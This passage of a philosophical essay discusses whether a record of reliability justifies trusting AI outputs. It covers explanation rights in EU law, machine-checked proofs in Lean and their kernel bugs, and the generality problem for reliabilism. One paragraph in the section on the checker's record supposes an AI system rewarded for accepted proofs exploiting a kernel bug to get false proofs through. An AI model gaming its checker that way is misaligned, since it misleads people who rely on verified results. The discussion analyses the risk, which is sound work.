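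Having such procedures does not guarantee fair treatment. Smart and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Reuben Binns and colleagues, which found that whether explanations helped people judge a decision's fairness depended on how and when they received them. A reviewer who approves every refusal gives applicants no real chance to overturn one. Human reviewers therefore need a track record as much as the system does.

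### The right to an explanation in European law

European law already gives some refused customers a right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and rest solely on automated processing. A company may sometimes make such a decision because a contract requires it or the customer has consented, but the customer can then give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. These rights are close to what Smart and colleagues mean by a wrapper. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract.

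In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what a customer is entitled to know about an automated credit assessment. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to the commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). According to the CJEU's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible for the assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Giving her only the algorithm is not enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court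 or regulator, which then decides how much of it she may see.

A company can do some of this without understanding how its system works internally. It can find out whether a higher income would have changed the result by entering a higher income and running the system again. Stating the "principles" that a large neural network applied may be much harder.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which humans take part. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, a person who believes the decision significantly harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These systems include ones that assess people's creditworthiness, as the trade body Leaseurope notes. The right was due to apply from 2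 August 2026. But the EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the main obligations for such systems now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those obligations, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed with them, so it is unclear whether a refused borrower can use Article 86 yet.

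### Betrayal and disappointment

Another argument that accuracy is not enough starts from Baier's distinction between trust and reliance. In her account, people who trust someone depend on that person's goodwill towards them, while people who merely rely on someone may depend only on that person's habits, fear or self-interest. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier imagines shoppers who learn that somebody has been poisoning food in the shops. They may have to keep buying food there and may rely on new security guards to frighten the poisoner off, but they no longer trust their fellow shoppers.

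Baier also mentions the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he didn't keep regular hours for their sake. A doctor who uses a diagnostic system because it has a good record seems to be in the neighbours' position.

Trust usually also involves leaving something to another person's discretion. One of Baier's examples is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. Even if he means well, he has taken on more than the parents entrusted to him. They could never have listed everything he shouldn't do, so they had to depend on him to understand the limits of the job. People who give an AI agent an open-ended task depend on it in a similar way, and its record on narrower tasks may be poor evidence of how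 it will use that discretion.

Goodwill may not be what distinguishes trust from reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that people trust strangers without assuming the strangers wish them well. And a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Some philosophers say that trusting a person just means judging that the risk of relying on her is low. Others think trust requires what Katherine Hawley called an "extra factor", but they disagree about what it is.

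### Whether anyone can trust an AI system

Durán and Pozzi review the dispute over whether AI can have this extra factor. Ryan argues that it can't, because AI systems have no feelings towards anyone and can't bear moral responsibility, so they can't be trusted on any account of trust that requires either. A third account treats trust as a calculation that the other party will do what is expected. AI systems can meet that standard, but Ryan thinks this account describes only reliance, and he would replace the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Hatherley similarly distinguishes relying on someone, which means predicting that she will do something, from trusting her, which means judging that she ought to do it.

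Other critics worry about the consequences of talking about trust in AI. Bryson expects companies to escape blame for their products by presenting the software as an independent agent. DeCamp and Tilburt fear that people who get used to trusting machines for their accuracy will place less value on the moral kind of trust they have in doctors.

Starke and colleagues defend trust in AI by arguing that AI systems have a minimal kind of agency. They compare these systems to a type of key once used in Berlin, which nobody could take out of the lock without locking the door. The key helped to make people lock up, so it was an agent in a weak sense. Lewis and Marsh add that assuming only humans can have agency would be unjustified. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency is enough for responsibility, and the example seems to support them. If the key broke and left the door open, the residents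 might complain to the locksmith, but it would be odd for them to resent the key.

Ferrario and colleagues describe trust without a moral element. In their view, a doctor who checks a system's performance for a while, finds it reliable and then stops monitoring it has begun to trust it. Durán and Pozzi object that people can also stop monitoring things they merely rely on. That seems right, and few people would call this trust in Baier's sense. But this is what Willison meant when he wrote about no longer reviewing his agent's code, and a good track record could justify it.

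Sutrop argues that trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions that develop and use it. Nickel similarly thinks that a doctor can hand some of her discretion to a system and expect it to work as it should, but that its makers are obliged to make sure it does. Durán and Pozzi reply that developers can't always foresee how a system that learns will behave. This doesn't seem a serious problem for Sutrop, because a company can be to blame for releasing a product whose behaviour it couldn't foresee.

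Schneier's *AI and Trust* gives an example that fits Sutrop's view well. A chatbot recommends a hotel, and the user can't tell whether it is the best one for her or whether the hotel has paid the company that owns the chatbot. If she found out about a payment, she could reasonably feel betrayed by the company rather than by the chatbot. Schneier therefore wants governments to regulate the organisations that control AI systems, not the systems themselves.

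### The reliabilist's reply

Reliabilists can accept most of this without changing their view of belief. The bank's staff may be justified in believing that an applicant will probably default even if the bank has no right to refuse her without a hearing. Kant's neighbours could be justified in believing that it was time for lunch, although he did not intend to help them. Reliabilists can reply that moral duties limit what people may do with a reliable system, and that a lack of goodwill limits what people can expect from it, but that neither makes it unreasonable to believe the system's output.

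The reply works well against the argument from trust. People learn from thermometers and tide tables, which can't betray anyone. Motives matter to belief when they affect what a system will do. If a company takes money from hotels, that is a reason to doubt its chatbot's advice about hotels, even if the chatbot has done well in tests on other subjects. But this is a doubt about how reliable the chatbot is on that subject.

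The reply also deals with one of Durán and Pozzi's own examples, Wu and Zhang's "criminal face" classifier. Durán and Pozzi say it can be called reliable but can't be trusted, because a judge who sent someone to prison for the shape of her nose would violate her rights. The judge would indeed violate her rights, but this would be true even if the classifier never made a mistake, because a court should punish people only for crimes they are proved to have committed. The violation is therefore no evidence that the classifier's outputs are false.

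The reply works much less well against Smart and colleagues, who had already granted that reliability can justify belief. They were asking what justifies a decision, and an answer about belief doesn't address that. Reliabilists also claim that demonstrated reliability justifies acting on outputs without checking each one. If they defend only the belief, they give up that claim for decisions like the bank's.

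She could try to keep it by treating appeals as part of the reliable process, since they raised the bank's accuracy from 95% to 97%. But then applicants would be entitled to an appeal only if appeals made the bank more accurate. Suppose the reviewers were less skilled and reversed as many correct refusals as wrongful ones. Accuracy would stay at 95%, and a reliabilist would have no reason to keep the reviewers. Yet the woman with someone else's debt on her file would still have a strong complaint if the bank got rid of them and refused to hear about the mix-up. The bank should get better reviewers instead. Gathering more evidence of the system's accuracy, as Schmidt and Blatt might recommend when the stakes are high, wouldn't help her either.

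Not every use of AI creates a duty of this kind. Doctors may prescribe lithium without knowing how it works, but the patient wants the same result and can refuse the drug. Film recommendations usually need even less justification, although Smart and colleagues note that they could reveal someone's sexual orientation where that would endanger them. The duty is clearest when an organisation uses a system to deny a person something important or take it away. A good record can then justify believing the output, but before acting on it, the organisation should be ready to tell the person the grounds and let them put their case to someone who can reverse the decision.

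## The case for checking outputs instead of trusting the system

A bank can't easily find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, but other outputs are much easier to check. If a chatbot answers that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone with a calculator can confirm it in seconds, whether or not the chatbot is usually good at arithmetic. Some people generalise from cases like this and hold that when a well-understood method can easily check an output, the reliability of the system that produced it doesn't matter. Trail of Bits takes a similar approach to AI-written code.

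Strictly, the producer's reliability is irrelevant only if the checker never accepts a wrong output. Let p be the share of a model's outputs that are right and e the share of its wrong outputs that the checker accepts. If the checker accepts every right output, then

P(right | accepted) = p / (p + (1 − p)e).

When e, the fraction of wrong outputs the checker accepts, is 0, every accepted output is right, even if the model rarely is. If the model is right only 1% of the time and e is one in 10,000, about 99% of accepted outputs are right. But if the checker is a tired human reviewer who misses one error in ten, only about 9% are. With a model that is right 90% of the time, about 99% of the outputs she accepted would be right, but she would mostly be relying on the model.

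### How a proof checker works

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that equal spheres cannot be stacked more densely than greengrocers stack oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and would say only that they were 99% sure it was right, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then had a computer check the proof, a project that lasted from 2003 to 2014. The best-known program for checking proofs is now Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft in 2013.

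In Lean, a statement and its proof are both pieces of code. This is a complete theorem:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The part before `:=` states that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. The part after it is the proof. The letter h stands for a given proof of "p and q", so `h.right` proves q and `h.left` proves p. Lean checks that the first item in the brackets proves q and the second proves p. If they were in the wrong order, Lean would reject the proof.

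People and AI systems use shortcuts when they write long proofs in Lean. The elaborator, a large part of Lean, expands these shortcuts into elementary steps, and the kernel, a much smaller part, checks those steps against a few logical rules. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. If the elaborator has a bug, or an AI system has written nonsense, the kernel should reject the result.

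Lean's developers keep the kernel small so that people can examine it closely and write their own versions to compare with it. A June 2026 presentation from Lean names three such versions, two written in the programming language Rust and one in Lean. Disagreements between kernels expose bugs, as disagreements between compilers did for Csmith's users.

### Checking one translation at a time

The same idea works for compilers. Instead of proving that a compiler translates every program correctly, as Leroy did for most of CompCert, engineers can write a second program, a validator, that examines each translation after the compiler has made it. In the notation of Leroy's definition, a validator is sound if the following holds for every source program S, every compiled program C and every behaviour B except going wrong:

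if Validate(S, C) = true and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B.

If the validator is sound, nobody has to trust the compiler. A bad translation fails the check, and the programmer can turn off some optimisations and try again.

Checking outputs helps most when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. For example, a compiler has to assign a program's variables to the processor's few registers, the fast slots that hold the values it is working on. No two variables can share a register while the program still needs both. Finding a good assignment takes elaborate code, but checking one only requires going through the program and looking for clashes. CompCert itself finds an assignment with unproved code, then checks it with code that has been proved correct.

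A language model could replace the unproved code. If a model mistranslated 100 of 10,000 C functions, a sound validator would reject all 100 translations, and the programmer could compile those functions with an ordinary compiler. The model's errors would waste some time, but they would not get into the finished program. A real validator would also reject some correct translations because it couldn't verify them, which would waste more time.

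### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones had none.

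One sign error in a manuscript without Lean code is very little evidence that machine checking works. About 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a randomly placed error would probably have fallen among them even if Lean did nothing. The way Lean's kernel works is a better reason to expect fewer errors in the checked proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but also expects some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 14 other proofs that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for research at this level.

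Lean code attached to a paper does not always prove the paper's main theorem. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't even state it, and OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

Buzzard therefore wants people to ask four questions about any proof in Lean. Does the formal statement match the theorem people had in mind? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly the formal statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean? In mid-November he wrote that nobody had yet worked through these questions for many of OpenAI's results, though he had no reason to think any would fail.

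People have answered all four questions for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the AI model Claude proved in November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. But the statement it proves fits on one line and was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, before Alpöge used it. Xataka reports that dozens of people compiled the code, that a separate tool confirmed it proves that exact statement, and that every available kernel accepted it. In Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says, "Does that mean I understand it? Not yet." People can still accept the result without understanding the proof or knowing how often Claude's proofs are right.

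### The 123 libraries

Proving software correct used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography, de Moura recalls in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source code libraries in a few weeks. The proofs fill 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

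The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed software huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. No fuzz test can try every input, because there are 2⁸⁰ possible inputs of just ten bytes, and running them all at a million a second would take about 38 billion years. Anthropic and its partner company, Theorem, turned existing tests into statements about every input up to a certain size, and Claude proved 239 of these statements.

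EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes what Claude proved about each entry point, the place where a fuzz test starts running a library's code. For any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmers wrote into the code and expected always to hold). This applies to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, and running in a model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. The kernel of Rocq, formerly called Coq, checked the proofs.

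Claude also found bugs, and for some libraries it had to repair the code before it could prove anything. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Those conditions probably explain why ordinary tests had missed it.

Because the proofs are about compiled code, people who rely on them don't have to trust the compiler. But most people run these libraries on other types of processor, using machine code that the proofs don't cover. The proofs also don't show that the libraries do what they are meant to do. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a blank square could satisfy the same property, as long as it didn't crash or break an assertion.

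### What people still have to trust

A proof checker can itself have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The proof checker Lean accepted the disproof only because of a bug in how its kernel handled certain complicated definitions. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan used the bug to write a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account that they had a fix ready an hour after the bug was reported.

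An independent kernel should have caught this, but Nanoda, one of the kernels written in Rust, had a different bug instead. The release notes for Lean 4.32.2 explain that a single proof could exploit both, as Kumar demonstrated. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof checkers, including Isabelle, have had bugs of this kind too.

Faults outside the kernel can also matter. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows an absurdly short proof with Lean's tick marks beside it. The fault was in a function that cuts up strings of text, and the developers have since fixed it. Later release notes for Lean describe a memory error that someone could have used, on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, to make the official kernel accept a contradiction.

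An electrical fault in the processor might also turn a rejection into an acceptance, but the same fault is very unlikely to occur on dozens of machines. For the Riemann hypothesis, people have in effect ruled out such a fault by running the check repeatedly.

### Correct and still wrong

A specification can leave out something that people wanted. Imagine that the specification for a sorting program says only that it must return a list of numbers in ascending order. This Python function meets it:

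```python
def sort(numbers):
    return []
```

A function that always returns an empty list meets a specification that only requires sorted output, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A better specification rules out this function by also requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. But a program that meets the better specification can still be wrong. A hospital might use it to arrange patients by urgency code. If the programmer assumed that 1 means most urgent, but the hospital uses 5 for that, the program would sort the codes correctly and put the least urgent patients first. No proof checker could find the mistake unless someone had written the hospital's convention into the specification.

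In early 2026, AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, in Lean and proved it correct. De Moura (2026) wrote in *Lean*, "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." The blog kirancodes.me then reported two bugs, and a commenter on Hacker News pointed out that both lay outside what the proofs covered. One let an attacker disable the program, which nobody had thought to rule out in the specification. The other was in the C++ code that Lean programs need in order to run.

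Mathematicians can make the same kind of mistake when they translate a theorem into Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement unless the checker has a bug. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous. If someone added the condition that c is smaller than a, the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof only a few lines long.

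### Where there is no cheap checker

People have nothing like Lean for most of the questions they ask AI systems. A doctor can sometimes check a diagnosis with a biopsy, but biopsies are expensive and can cause harm, and one reason to use the system is to avoid unnecessary ones. Anyone can check a forecast by waiting, but by then it is too late to act on it. With advice, even waiting may not help. Someone who leaves her job on a chatbot's advice will never know how things would have gone if she had stayed.

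Partial checks are often possible. A pharmacy's software can reject any dose above the permitted maximum, whether a person or an AI suggested it, but a dose below the maximum can still be wrong for a particular patient. A check like this misses many errors, so e is large and the model's reliability matters again.

Checking can also take as much work as doing the task. To be sure that a summary of a 300-page report leaves out nothing important, someone has to read the report. Even a proof in Lean can take a lot of computing power to check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) puts Claude's proof of the theorem at 13 million lines. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof, his own computer ran out of memory. He could compile it only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory.

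Sometimes the statement of a theorem takes the most work to check. The company Axiom Math announced in October 2026 that it had a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Understanding the formal statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is less circular than it sounds, because the list is supposed to be complete, so a badly defined group would probably leave a gap in it and make the theorem false.

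### The checker's own record

Reliabilists can reply that checking outputs only moves the question of trust from the AI system to the checker. Most people who accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis have never read Lean's kernel. They trust the kernel largely because of its track record, since mathematicians have used it for years and it has very rarely been wrong. The July bug strengthens this reply, because the people who understood the kernel best had overlooked it.

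Defenders of checking can answer that a kernel is small enough to understand. Several people have understood the rules well enough to write their own kernels, whereas nobody understands how a large language model works well enough to write one out. Ordinary users can rely on the people who understand kernels, much as the police officer relies on whoever certified her robot.

This seems right, although some record is still needed. People have made mistakes about small programs too, and years of failed attempts to break a kernel are good evidence that people haven't overlooked much in it. The kernel's record is also easier to interpret than a model's, because the kernel applies the same few rules to a proof about prime numbers as to one about decompression.

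But most of that record comes from people who were trying to prove true theorems, not to fool the kernel. An AI system rewarded for every accepted proof might come across a bug and exploit it, as Kumar's disproof did. The value of e would then depend on whether the system looked for ways to get false proofs accepted, as well as on the checker, though still not on how often the system was right. People who check such proofs should run them through several independent kernels, and Kumar has shown that two may not be enough.

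## Which domain a record of reliability covers

Every record of reliability, including that of Lean's kernel, comes from particular cases and is weaker evidence about different ones. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how her country taxes a pension from abroad. She could judge the chatbot by its accuracy on all questions, on tax questions, or on questions about foreign pensions, and the three figures might differ widely.

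### The generality problem

Philosophers noticed this difficulty in reliabilism long before anyone applied it to AI. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes a woman called Smith who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes there is a maple tree near the house. Her belief is clearly justified, and a reliabilist would say this is because a reliable process produced it. But the events in Smith's eyes and brain happened only once, and only a type of process can have a tendency to get things right. What happened to Smith belongs to many types, including seeing, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). People are good at some of these and bad at others.

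Until reliabilists say which type counts, their theory implies nothing about Smith. Conee and Feldman set three conditions for an answer. It must follow a general rule, so that people can't choose a type to get the verdict they want. The types it selects must be about as reliable as the beliefs are justified. And it must not replace reliabilism with a different theory, as it would if the only two types were "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". Everyday categories fail because they are too broad. A hasty glance can justify Smith in believing that there is a tree in the garden, but not that it has exactly 4,212 leaves. After also trying categories from science and conversational context, Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

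The blogger rodney raises the same question about a coding assistant that finds a bug. The process might be AI inference in general, this model's inference, this model debugging Python, or this model dealing with this type of error in this codebase after this prompt.

Some philosophers reply that the problem is not special to reliabilism. Others, such as Mark Heller, think the right type varies with the context. That idea suits AI fairly well, since people usually consult a system for some purpose. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes the purpose in the definition of computational reliabilism, so that a person is justified in accepting an output as adequate for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task. But someone still has to describe the task, and "answering tax questions" and "answering questions about foreign pensions"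 are both fair descriptions of what the chatbot is doing.

### What an average hides

The choice can make a large difference. Suppose the chatbot's makers tested it on 1,000 tax questions. It was right about 99% of the 900 that involved only domestic income and 59% of the 100 that involved income from abroad. Its overall accuracy was

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95.

An accountant whose clients' questions divide equally between the two kinds would find it much less accurate:

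0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.79.

The makers' figure of 95% is correct, but it applies only to people whose questions come in the same proportions as the test. Foreign income accounted for 100 of the 1,000 test questions and 41 of the 50 errors, so the woman with the foreign pension should expect 59% accuracy on questions about it.

Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, trained IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system from the 2010s that recommended cancer treatments. *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice for Patients with Cancer in China* (Zhou et al., 2019) compared its recommendations with the treatments Chinese doctors had chosen for 362 patients. The two agreed in 96% of ovarian cancer cases but only 12% of stomach cancer cases. One likely reason is that doctors in East Asia often treat stomach cancer with S-1, a drug that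 was not approved in the United States. The study measured agreement rather than correctness, and the Chinese doctors may sometimes have been wrong. Still, a hospital in China could not have assumed that a good record in New York would carry over to its own patients. Whether it did depended on the type of cancer as well as the country, since the system's recommendations for ovarian cancer fitted Chinese practice well.

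A system can also do better at one part of a job than another in the same place. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that, in the 2026 hurricane season up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's forecasting model predicted storms' paths better than the official US forecasts, by up to 30% at five days ahead, but only matched them on strength. Officials therefore had a reason to prefer the model's forecast when deciding which stretch of coast to evacuate, but not when deciding whether a shelter's roof would survive the wind.

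High scores on general tests can mislead employers in the same way. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it sets for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

### Reliable here, unreliable everywhere

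The philosopher Stefan Buijsman thinks it is enough for a process to be reliable in a local range of circumstances, as Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. He has used AI as an example to argue that reliability should never be an average over everything a process might do.

Buijsman imagines someone who can't see a photograph and simply believes an AI system that labels it "dog". The system's makers have tested it and found it more than 90% accurate. Is she justified in believing that the photograph shows a dog?

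A user isn't justified in trusting an AI system on its record if the system has to be reliable over all possible inputs. Any grid of coloured dots is a possible input, and most such grids are meaningless static, which a classifier will usually label anyway. Tiny changes to a picture of a yellow bus can also make a classifier label it "ostrich". Even a system that does well in tests can misclassify realistic pictures. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues tested an image classifier of the time on vehicles in many positions. It recognised a school bus and a motor scooter with complete confidence when they were the usual way up. But it labelled a scooter doing a wheelie a parachute, an overturned bus a snowplough and an overturned fire engine a bobsleigh, and it misclassified 97% of the possible poses. That classifier is long out of date, but Buijsman only needs the general point that a system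 can be excellent on the inputs it normally gets and poor on the rest.

It seems wrong to say that nobody could ever learn from such a system that a photograph has a dog in it. Buijsman therefore concludes that the relevant range must be smaller than all possible inputs.

An obvious reply is that we have described the process too broadly. The woman is really using the process "believing the classifier about ordinary photographs taken the right way up", which is reliable wherever anyone uses it. Buijsman answers that most existing solutions to the generality problem don't allow this, because they classify processes by what goes on in the believer's mind or by how people ordinarily describe it:

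- Juan Comesaña classifies a process by the evidence it starts from. Her evidence is always that the system gave a certain label, whichever way up the photograph was.
- Erik Olsson and Martin Jönsson go by the descriptions people naturally give. Most people would just say that she believes it because the computer said so.
- Jack Lyons goes by the steps her mind follows and the factors that change how it works. A difference in a photograph that she can't see doesn't change anything in her mind.

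All three accounts put the good and bad photographs under the same broad process. James Beebe's account separates them, but it has a serious flaw.

### How narrowing goes too far

Beebe proposed in 2004 that we should keep dividing a process as long as the divisions change how often it produces true beliefs. Smith's eyesight works better in good light and at close range, so the description of her process should include those conditions, but not the day of the week, which makes no difference. The relevant process is the broadest one whose reliability no further division would change. This sounds like good advice for testing AI, since it would have separated the chatbot's answers about foreign income from the rest.

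Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, prove that the procedure either fails to settle on any process or makes reliability the same thing as truth. Let T be a process that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Divide it into T+, the cases in which it produced a true belief, and T−, the cases in which it produced a false one. Then

P(true | T+) = 1 and P(true | T−) = 0.

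Dividing the beliefs that process T produces into true and false ones gives two groups, with reliabilities of 1 and 0. Both differ from P(true | T), which lies between 0 and 1, so Beebe's rule requires the division. The same argument applies to any process with a mixed record. If the dividing ever stops, every true belief comes from a perfectly reliable process and every false belief from a perfectly unreliable one, so a lucky guess would be justified.

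Ignoring small differences doesn't help. If T is right 80% of the time, it differs from T− by 0.8, which is a large difference. Dutant and Olsson show that the result holds for any cut-off below one half, since T must differ from at least one of T+ and T− by one half or more.

Another possible repair is to forbid divisions that refer to whether the belief was true, but this could still count a bad method as reliable. Suppose a man calls every tree with large leaves a maple. In a maple wood he would nearly always be right. The rule allows the division "standing near maple trees", which doesn't mention whether his belief is true, so it could count his method as reliable whenever he is near a maple.

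People who test AI systems can make much the same mistake. The chatbot's makers could claim 100% accuracy by leaving out the 50 questions it got wrong. Nobody would do this so openly, but they might look through the errors, notice that ten involved farm partnerships, and advertise the chatbot as 96% accurate "excluding farm partnerships". They would need to test it on new questions to find out whether it is bad at farm partnerships or got those ten wrong by chance.

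It is sensible to define the domain before looking at the results, using features that a user can recognise before she knows whether the answer is right. This won't satisfy Conee and Feldman, because several domains could meet the condition for the same question. But someone who relies on demonstrated reliability needs only the best evidence about her next answer, not the one true description of the process they ask for. If there are good figures for foreign pensions, she should use those rather than the figures for tax as a whole. If there are none, the general figure is a weak guide, and it gets weaker the less her question resembles the ones in the test. She can't keep narrowing the domain, because a very narrow one will contain too few tests to show much.

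### Cases like this one

Instead of narrowing the process, Buijsman keeps it broad and measures its reliability only over cases that resemble the actual one in two ways.

The cases in a record of reliability must have outputs similar to the one in question. If a system has labelled something "hammer", the relevant cases are those in which it gives that label and those in which it should. This matters because image classifiers have been good at recognising teapots and hammers but bad at recognising screens and printers.

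The cases a record covers must also have similar inputs. In a 2018 study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that systems for classifying gender from photographs were about 99% accurate for white men, but accuracy was as low as 65.3% for the worst-served group. On Buijsman's view, someone could be justified in believing the output about a white man but might not be justified in believing it about a Black woman. He argues that an appeal to "normal conditions" fails to separate these cases, because both faces are normal and the makers meant the system for both. He also doesn't think the makers' intentions should decide the matter, since the designers of the language model GPT-3 didn't foresee many of the tasks it turned out to be good at.

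The range must also be reasonably wide, and it must not be chosen because the process succeeds there. Otherwise adding two numbers would count as a reliable way to multiply them when both are 2. The success must not be accidental either. A classifier that does well on white men's faces because its makers trained it on such faces meets this condition, although Buijsman admits he has no full account of what makes reliability non-accidental.

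He suggests that researchers could measure similarity as a distance. One measure from the machine-learning literature adds up the differences between two cases x and x′, feature by feature:

distance(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / mₖ

Here xₖ is the value of feature k, and mₖ is how much that feature typically varies. Dividing by mₖ keeps large numbers such as incomes from outweighing small ones such as ages. Suppose incomes in a bank's data typically vary by €10,000 and ages by eight years. Two applicants who differ by €5,000 and four years are at a distance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If they differ by €40,000 and are the same age, the distance is 4.

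The result depends on which features go into the sum. If the bank leaves out self-employment, a shopkeeper and a civil servant could be at distance zero even though its system is much worse at judging shopkeepers. So the generality problem remains, as a question about which similarities count. Similarity between questions to a chatbot is even harder to measure. Changing "spouse" to "former spouse" adds one word to a long question about tax and may reverse the answer. Buijsman gives a good reason to look at nearby cases, but people who know the subject still have to decide which cases are near.

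### When conditions change

Test results are evidence about future cases only if those cases resemble the tested ones. Grote and colleagues explain that if the test cases are a random sample from the same source as the future cases, the success rate in a large test is probably close to the system's later accuracy. This guarantee disappears when the future cases come from a different source, a change statisticians call distribution shift.

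Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. The accountant's questions were more often about foreign income than those in the chatbot makers' test, but the chatbot answered each kind of question as accurately as it had in the test. She could calculate her own figure of 79% from the makers' results if they published them separately for the two kinds.

A change in the right answers is worse. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, a customer who suddenly bought a lot of garden equipment was worth checking for card fraud. In the spring of 2020, he was probably stuck at home. As the virus mutated, many of the symptoms that had first helped to identify it also became less predictive. Reweighting the old test cases could not have corrected for these changes, because their recorded answers were now wrong.

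Using a system can change the conditions in which it operates. If a government imposes a lockdown because a model predicts a wave of infections, the wave may never come. In other cases the world stays the same, but the system has learned something that holds only in one place. An image classifier may learn to detect a disease from notes that staff write in the margins of scans, and then fail at a hospital where nobody writes them. Grote and colleagues see no general way to guarantee that a system will stay reliable despite these problems. Developers mostly work by trial and error, testing systems on data from elsewhere and retraining them.

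Change over time also raises a question that reliabilists have mostly ignored. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, asks which period of a process's performance determines whether it is reliable now. The period could be its whole history, the time around the present, or a span that includes the future. His example is storm forecasting, which improved with better instruments and might get worse if climate change makes the weather more erratic. Frise argues that every plausible choice of period has unacceptable consequences for reliabilism.

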